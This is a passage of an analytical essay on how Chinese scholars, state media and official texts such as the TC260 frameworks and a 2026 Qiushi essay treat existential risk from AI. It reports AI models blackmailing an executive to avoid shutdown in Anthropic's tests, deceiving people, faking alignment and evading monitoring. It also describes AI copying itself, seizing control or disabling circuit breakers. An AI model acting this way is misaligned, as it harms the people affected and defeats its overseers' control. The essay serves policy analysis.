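Bostrom could accept much of this. Yudkowsky's chapter also warned against imagining AI as human, and a machine can be dangerous without a face or feelings. Where a fear comes from also doesn't settle whether it is justified. Someone who first heard about asteroid impacts in a disaster film can still be right to want astronomers to look for asteroids.

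Xu's claim about the limits of human wisdom would answer Bostrom, but Xu's own example of AlphaGo counts against it. The program improved by playing tens of thousands of games against itself and then beat the best human players, so it did more than pass on what people knew. Xu points out that Go has exact rules and that AlphaGo could not use its skill elsewhere. Those limits were a better reason for calm in 2022 than they are now that a single language model can write, program and answer questions in many fields.

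In the article, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Xu wrote that software able to chat as freely as the one in the film *Her* was far beyond existing technology. He was still unimpressed in *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (2023), where he attributed ChatGPT's partial success to "brute" investment in training data and saw no real scientific innovation. He found that it could imitate familiar patterns of dialogue but not a literary character's inner conflict. His objection had moved from whether machines could converse to whether they had any insight into people. Even if they have none, they would still worry Bostrom unless that lack stopped them from planning or from manipulating people.

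Wang Xingfu, one of Xu's colleagues in the philosophy school, was more worried. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (2023), Wang asked whether ChatGPT gives people new powers or is a trap in which they dethrone themselves.

Xu's view of weapons has also become harder to hold. Chen Yun's *Digital governance in the AI era* (2026) describes how the American defence department pressed Anthropic to lift its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. This doesn't refute Xu, because commanders would still have decided where to send such weapons, but at least one powerful customer wanted the option of less human control.

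### A distant danger and nearer ones

In July 2017 the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review* printed a one-page round-up by Zhu Yehua (2017), *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Will AI threaten humanity? Two opposed views"). Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking represented the alarmed side, while most of those urging calm were Chinese researchers. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said recent breakthroughs were all in narrow applications and strong AI was still a very long way off. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called AI a new kind of tool and said workers would change roles rather than lose their jobs.

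The round-up was a selection of quotations, not a survey, so it can't show how common either view was. The two sides were also partly discussing different questions. To illustrate Hawking's belief that AI threatens humanity, Zhu quoted a warning about middle-class jobs. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, whose newspaper column prompted the round-up, thought the real threats were economic imbalance and a shift in global power. A reader who agreed with Wang about jobs could easily have thought that Wang had also answered Hawking on extinction.

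Zhong Xinlong heads AI research at a centre within the government think tank CCID. After Hinton's 2025 speech in Shanghai, he told the state newspaper Global Times that science fiction had influenced how people imagine machine intelligence, and that some discussion had fallen into "selling anxiety". He warned that strict limits based on unclear, long-term risks could make China miss a valuable period for development (Chen Zishuai and Li Jing, 2025, *数字智能是否会取代生物智能?*), but he also warned against having no sense of danger at all.

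Whether this is good advice depends on how far away the danger is. A country can wait ten years before restricting AI if the danger is 50 years off, but that would be too late if it is five years off. Deng's estimate looks less plausible now that many developers expect AGI within a few years. They have commercial reasons to exaggerate, but Chinese commentators have also noticed how fast AI is improving. Li Zheng, in another Global Times article, wrote that language models had improved at least a hundredfold every year and a half since 2018, faster than society could understand or absorb, and called for strong guardrails.

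The 2023 pause letter led Chinese academics to discuss the danger in more detail. In Wenhui Bao that May, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance said that people had repeatedly learned to manage new technologies. Manufacturers put brakes on cars before selling them widely, and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. Liang admitted that AI was developing unusually fast but expected it to remain a tool. The history of cars is a weak guide to Bostrom's problem, because engineers could study each crash and improve the next model. People might not get a second chance with a machine that behaved well until it was too strong to stop.

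Zeng Yi, who had signed the letter, told the same newspaper that generative AI could turn potential risks into real ones within weeks, and that even six months was too short to prepare. Zeng thought the challenge might be more urgent than climate change. Zeng wanted to slow down even while describing existing models as information processing that only looks intelligent, with no concept of a self and no real understanding.

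The newspaper itself gave a milder account of the letter. Its reporter wrote that the signatories were worried about losing the meaning of human life and damaging social relations, not about AI overtaking human intelligence. Yet the reporter had just listed one of the letter's questions, about whether to develop non-human minds that might eventually surpass and replace us.

Other Chinese signatories had very different reasons for supporting a pause, so a signature on the letter is poor evidence that someone feared extinction. In the South China Morning Post article *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, a signatory named Cai said that people had only a couple of years left and could not "simply pray" that a stronger AI would have compassion for them. Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong wanted time to decide how students should use ChatGPT.

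Opposition to the pause is equally poor evidence that someone thought AI was safe. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (CLAI and CAIEG, 2023) describes Zeng's 2023 poll of 566 people, in which about 31% opposed the pause and another 30% doubted that it would work. Some said the benefits of large models outweighed the harms, and others said nobody could really stop development. Only some argued that the models were overrated and the worries meaningless. About 83% of those who did not support the pause still wanted compulsory safety and ethics rules.

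The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms was common in the West too. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran a Reuters story, *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023), about four experts unhappy that the pause letter had cited their work. A Chinese version on the website of the Hong Kong brokerage uSMART included critics' charge that the letter's organisers put imagined doomsday scenes ahead of racist and sexist bias in existing software. The American scientist Gary Marcus signed the letter but told AFP two months later that the threat to human existence might be "overblown", according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023).

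In *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, Gong (2023) answered the critics in the state-run Science and Technology Daily. Gong thought the letter was imperfect but right in spirit, because nobody could say who would be responsible if AI threatened human survival. But most of Gong's examples were about cheating students, phishing and misinformation, so a reader could agree that AI needed stronger rules without believing that it threatened human survival. The examples also suggest that work on these everyday harms need not compete with work on the larger danger, since independent checks on new models could help with both.

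### Whose interests the warning serves

The most political objection comes from Dong Ting of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, first published in China Daily, Dong (2025) observes that scientists and officials from many countries appear to take Hinton's warnings seriously, yet continue to compete with one another. Dong asks why the threat doesn't unite them if it really endangers everyone's survival.

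Dong argues that countries also compete to define the risk. People can measure the blast and radiation of a nuclear weapon, but nobody can yet prove whether the worst danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover. Whoever defines the risk therefore gains influence over the rules. American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes its companies "both sources of danger and essential partners in control".

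Dong's argument applies to everyone, not only the United States. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can use its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise the safety methods they are known for.

Two countries might keep racing, however, even if both sincerely fear the result. Suppose they believe that racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that if only one of them stops, the risk falls to 15% but the other gains a decisive lead (the figures are invented). Neither may be willing to stop alone. *AI 2027* describes this situation, and Zhao Tingyang made a similar point about people who each pursue their own interest. A failure to cooperate is therefore little evidence that the danger is a political invention.

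Proposals to limit AI also don't all serve American interests. A pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI and given Chinese companies time to catch up, whereas Amodei's proposed chip controls would hold back China. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect the motives behind the chip controls and still accept that superintelligence is dangerous.

Western critics make a commercial version of the same charge. In 2023 Andrew Ng, the former Baidu scientist, accused large technology companies of encouraging fear of extinction to bring in rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Concern about which country benefits is more distinctive of the Chinese debate. The Zhihu users who called *AI 2027* anti-Chinese expressed it much more bluntly than Dong.

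Many of those users objected to the people making the argument, as did those who, in Lao Mein's account, disliked effective altruism but not the idea of dangerous AI. A reader who laughs at Amodei's warning but would trust the same warning from Andrew Yao doesn't object to the argument itself. Dong doesn't reject the argument either, writing that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality" and that technical research and safeguards remain essential.

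Dong's solution is less convincing than the diagnosis. Dong wants different countries to try different rules and learn from the results, instead of adopting one global agreement. This is sensible for problems such as biased software, where a failed experiment in one country does limited damage. It would not work for a machine that could escape and harm everyone, because other countries would suffer from the failure before they could learn from it.

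### Machines that do what they were designed to do

Michael Edesess, a mathematician and economist who teaches at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in China Daily in January 2026. *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (Edesess, 2026) argues that pessimists mistake the normal working of chatbots for signs of rebellion. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

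The main example is a 2023 conversation in which the journalist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about its "dark desires", and it told him that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Edesess explains that a language model learns which words are likely to follow others, and that the chatbot's training text included many romance novels, so it continued the conversation as a novel might. On this account, the chatbot had no secret feelings and did "precisely what it was designed to do".

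This explains the declaration of love well and usefully warns against treating such episodes as evidence of a hidden will. But although engineers "designed" the program to produce likely text, nobody at Microsoft intended it to break up a marriage, and when Roose asked the company what had happened, its staff could not explain. Zhang Weiqiang of the AI security company RealAI had made both points in Wenhui Bao in 2023, saying that a chatbot's wild statements were technical defects, not self-awareness, but that even developers could not predict exactly what a model would produce.

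A machine can follow its design and still be unsafe because, as Russell warned, its makers may have given it a faulty objective. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI without understanding the result. If they are right, engineers can't simply check the design either.

By the time Edesess wrote, there was also more relevant evidence than Roose's conversation. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies handled email for a fictional business. The models had harmless business goals, but some found out that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and they threatened to reveal the affair without being told to use blackmail. The researchers had built the situation to leave few other options, so the tests don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Such blackmail would still harm a real executive even if, as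 Edesess could argue, the models had learned it from thrillers.

Academics quoted in the Chinese business press in April 2023 made a related objection, that GPT-4 only followed human instructions and was nowhere near self-awareness. Some later Chinese coverage avoids confusing danger with self-awareness. An article about *AI 2027* on 环球网 (Huanqiu, the Global Times website) cites Katja Grace, who had led the reading group on Bostrom's book, and says that what matters is an AI's ability, not whether it is conscious. It adds that developers may reward a model for honesty, finishing tasks and improving itself, and that the model could make a disastrous choice when these aims conflict. The article also asks whether the risk is real or whether a story about the future has captured people's attention.

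Both sides of this dispute are largely Western, and Chinese readers who doubt Western warnings can find most of the arguments they need in Western rebuttals. Edesess was responding, in English, to an American book and an American podcast. The American writer Michael Shermer had denied in 2017 that AI was an existential threat, and Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replied that Shermer had misunderstood the actual problems of AI safety. The Global Times article on Hinton also quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the American company Meta, who said existing AI was dumber than a cat.

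### Chen Yun between utopia and doom

In an article submitted in June 2025 and revised before publication in 2026, Chen Yun, a political scientist at Fudan, looks for a position between enthusiasm and despair. Chen contrasts two groups in Silicon Valley. "Effective accelerationists" want to develop AI as fast as possible, and Chen says some would accept the end of humanity as a step in evolution. Supporters of superalignment put safety first, even if this slows progress.

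Chen is closer to the cautious group but worries about more than extinction. Algorithms already influence what people buy and believe, and technology companies collect payments from everyone who depends on their platforms, as medieval lords collected rent. Chen proposes a global committee to supervise AI, more teaching of the humanities, and an hour a day of serious reading away from screens. The committee might help control a superintelligence, while the reading would help people think for themselves but do little to stop a superintelligence that had already escaped.

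Some of Chen's evidence is the kind that Xu complained about. Chen refers several times to *The Matrix* and treats posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, as possible signs of an awakening. By 2 February 2026 the site had over 1.5 million registered agents, some of which had posted complaints about their owners or questions about changing their own code. Edesess's explanation fits these posts well, since the human writing used to train models contains many complaints about bosses.

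Chen's main point is that people who shrug off prophecies of doom are more frightening than the prophecies themselves, and it doesn't depend on these examples. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international think tank, warned in *The Limits to Growth* that unlimited growth could lead to collapse in the first half of the 21st century. Chen writes that people listened and changed how they produced and lived, so the collapse did not happen.

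The comparison is a reasonable argument for listening to warnings, but it can't show that this one is correct. The first half of the century isn't over, and if no disaster comes, that could be because people prevented it or because it was never coming. In *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, Xie (2025), a management scholar in Hangzhou, separates two claims that enthusiasts and pessimists often combine. Xie sees AI as a small part of human automation technology and rejects the idea that it will replace people, but still thinks it could destroy them.

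## Existential-risk language in official Chinese texts

Versions of the warning about runaway AI were already appearing in official documents while commentators in the state press were still playing down the danger. Singer and colleagues trace several of the earlier ones in their history of China's AI safety institute.

| Date | Text | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the Ministry of Science and Technology | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
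| July 2024 | Decision of the Party's Third Plenum | Calls for an AI safety supervision and regulation system |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | AI might attempt "to seize control from humans" |
| February 2025 | Launch document of the China AI Safety and Development Association | Some AI systems may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" |
| April 2025 | Official summary of a Politburo study session on AI | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
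| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | After sudden leaps in intelligence, AI might compete with people for control |
| November 2026 | Essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* | An intelligence explosion might threaten human survival |

The most authoritative texts use the vaguest wording. The Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set out policy for the next five years, listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation of its decision mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu Province was more specific in *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology". The explicit warnings appear in a signed essay and in documents from a standards committee and a network of research institutes, none of which impose obligations on companies.

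### The loss-of-control passages

TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, is a committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists AI risks and suggests countermeasures. Loss of control is the last risk on the list, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the social order. In a single sentence, the committee raises the possibility that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people.

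Bostrom expects almost any advanced machine to pursue resources as an intermediate goal, and copying itself would help a machine survive. But the framework gives no reason why a machine would do either. It also mentions self-awareness, which Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on.

TC260's countermeasures don't fit this danger well. For ethical risks, it recommends checking training data and outputs for discrimination, and adding emergency controls to AI used in areas such as government and critical infrastructure. Such controls might stop a faulty system in a power station, but not one that had already copied itself elsewhere. In another passage, "loss of control" means that a system fails after misuse or an outside attack.

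Version 2.0 repeats the list almost unchanged but adds a new beginning, in which AI may experience "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" (translation from *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang, China Daily, 2025). This is closer to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, although the passage doesn't describe AI causing the leap by improving itself.

The new version also covers prevention in more detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix that puts human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI. For extreme situations, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". Less than two months earlier, Hinton had told an audience in Shanghai that a machine cleverer than people would talk them out of using such a switch. An automatic circuit breaker would avoid this problem, but only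 if the machine couldn't disable it.

Chinese experts described the new version in stronger terms. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. He counted both AI becoming uncontrollable and people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction among these risks. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The Cyberspace Administration published Wang's commentary on its website, so it presumably did not object to that interpretation.

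### The *Qiushi* essay

The most explicit warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. Qing Yuan (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that "frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints" (前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象). Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be a major risk "threatening human survival" (威胁人类生存).

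This is much closer to Bostrom than either version of the framework is. It combines an intelligence explosion, the wrong goals and a threat to human survival in one sentence, and doesn't make the danger depend on consciousness. Qing states as fact that the signs exist, without giving an example, but presents the threat to survival only as a possibility.

According to jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". The reading is natural because 爆发 is also the ordinary word for a volcanic eruption or an epidemic outbreak. It makes the process sound less technical but does not change the warning about survival.

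jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

*Qiushi* gives no affiliation for Qing Yuan (青原), and Party publications often use pen names, so the name may not belong to a single person. The essay's authority comes from the journal, whose editors are very unlikely to print a claim about human survival that they thought the leadership rejected. Publication there is still weaker approval than a Politburo statement. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the warning in an extract from the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

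The warning is one sentence in an essay of more than 3,000 characters. It follows passages on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing then discusses the gap between rich and poor countries, and later criticises "certain countries" for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs.

Qing's remedies, which are milder than the warning, include sharing tools for detecting risks, drawing safety red lines and letting each country choose its own form of regulation. Because rival powers distrust one another, Qing advises them to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This could build trust over many years, but it would be a poor plan if an intelligence explosion were close. The essay ends by comparing AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse able to run a thousand *li* in a day,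 which people must learn to ride well.

### From foreign debates to officials

According to Sheehan, foreign arguments could reach texts like these through academics, journalists and company researchers in China, who follow debates abroad, digest them and pass on to officials what seems useful. Singer and colleagues explain that academics matter so much in this process because they offer technical knowledge and news from other countries, and many advise senior leaders. University presidents are usually Party officials, which keeps research priorities close to the government's.

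Some Chinese experts with official roles or recognition have also warned of existential risk from AI. Xue Lan chaired the body that published the 2021 ethical norms and signed two statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western experts have warned of such risk. Zeng Yi signed the 2023 statement on extinction and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. In January 2026 he discussed superintelligence with a commentator in a *People's Daily* dialogue, under a headline about why the whole world was paying attention to it. Andrew Yao, whom Xi Jinping had just praised in a public letter, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

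Translation sometimes helped make a foreign warning look Chinese. Tsinghua's introduction to its translation of the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues named Yao as one of three Turing Award winners leading the work and gave the Tsinghua posts of Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin. A Chinese official could therefore read the paper as advice from Tsinghua professors.

The China AI Safety and Development Association followed this route most closely. It grew out of the worries of a few scientists in the late 2010s. When Britain and the United States created safety institutes in November 2023, these scientists and their allies saw a chance to create a Chinese one.

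Several groups then competed to become China's official AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September showed the United Nations a slide about a national research network. Other institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent the official institute. The body that emerged in February 2025 brought together several existing organisations, including Tsinghua, BAAI and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government didn't have to choose between them.

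The scientists' influence is clearest in the new Chinese body's launch document, which covered existential risk even though other governments were losing interest in it. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese version of the document is less definite than the English. It proposes only to give early warning (进行预警) of dangerous systems, while the English proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for them.

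Members of the association didn't have to share a fear of superintelligence. One member is CCID, the think tank of Zhong Xinlong, who later argued against strict limits on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may be there to represent AI developers' interests.

### What came from the West

The strongest evidence of foreign influence concerns institutions rather than books. The association's launch document lists evaluation, research and standards as the work of safety institutes, largely matching the three functions the British institute announced in 2023. The state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology says in its 2024 report on AI risk that it drew widely on other countries' policies and on industry practice.

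The framework's passage on loss of control gives no source, so its origin can only be inferred from its wording. It mentions AI copying itself and acquiring resources, which outside testers checked whether GPT-4 could do before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The experts behind the framework came from research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and many of them would have known about such tests. The mention of self-awareness suggests a different origin. Liu and colleagues had treated machine consciousness as a source of danger in their 2021 paper, as had Zhao Tingyang, and the idea is common in science fiction. The committee could therefore have written the whole sentence even if none of its members had read *Superintelligence*.

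In 2025, a glossary by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy reported that Chinese writing had no definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI. This is slight evidence that the concept came from abroad, since one that had grown out of Chinese research would probably have been defined. But 失控 is also an everyday word that many writers would see no need to define.

Chinese officials also had their own reasons to worry about control. Their first binding rules on AI mainly aimed to keep politically sensitive material offline, and Sheehan and Singer think the Party fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The 2021 call to keep AI always under human control came before ChatGPT and the joint statements with Western scientists. A nearly identical phrase, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, appears in the *Qiushi* essay. Qing recommends systems for technical monitoring,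 risk warning and emergency response, the same three things the Politburo had asked for in April 2025. The essay therefore describes its remedies largely in Party language, although its warning sounds like Bostrom's.

By November 2026, Qing could have found that warning in many places besides a translated book. Hinton had spoken in Shanghai, and Chinese company leaders were openly discussing AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The signs of models escaping human constraints may be results from published tests. Singer and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people, pretended to share human values or got around monitoring. This evidence could worry an official who had never heard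 of Bostrom, though much of it came from Western companies that were looking for the behaviour he and others had predicted.

Nobody seems to have documented a direct path from one of the translated books to an official text. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues comes closest, because it drew heavily on Bostrom and had state funding. Gao Wen, a co-author, lectured the Politburo, but three years before the paper came out.

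### Diplomacy or policy?

Sceptics can still doubt that this language matters. jacquesthibs points out that even the *Qiushi* essay doesn't call for slowing AI development. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite Xi's remarks at the Politburo session as a sign that the scientists behind the association may be influencing China's leaders. But the session took place three months after DeepSeek's success, which had given leaders a separate reason to think about powerful Chinese models.

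The association fits the sceptical account well. In June 2025 it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The Chinese association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

The *Qiushi* essay on shared danger also came out at a convenient time, three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although China's short account of the meeting added little detail. The essay may not have been timed for the meeting, since it appeared in the regular mid-November issue of *Qiushi*, a twice-monthly journal published in Chinese mainly for Party officials. The journal's website also repeated the warning eight days after the two leaders met.

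The framework is harder to dismiss as diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is Chinese, although it has an official English translation and TC260 says it wrote the first version to promote agreement among governments. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's national cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Version 1.0 had led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

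The framework affects Chinese rules on some risks more than others. The standards from its plan that TC260 had completed by October 2025 dealt with labelling AI-generated content, which fits the government's long-standing concern with controlling information. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both words and practice. Version 1.0 does recommend registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. If the government made this compulsory and required developers to test whether such systems could copy themselves, Chinese companies would have to spend time and money complying, and the rule would be much better evidence of official concern than further statements about human survival.
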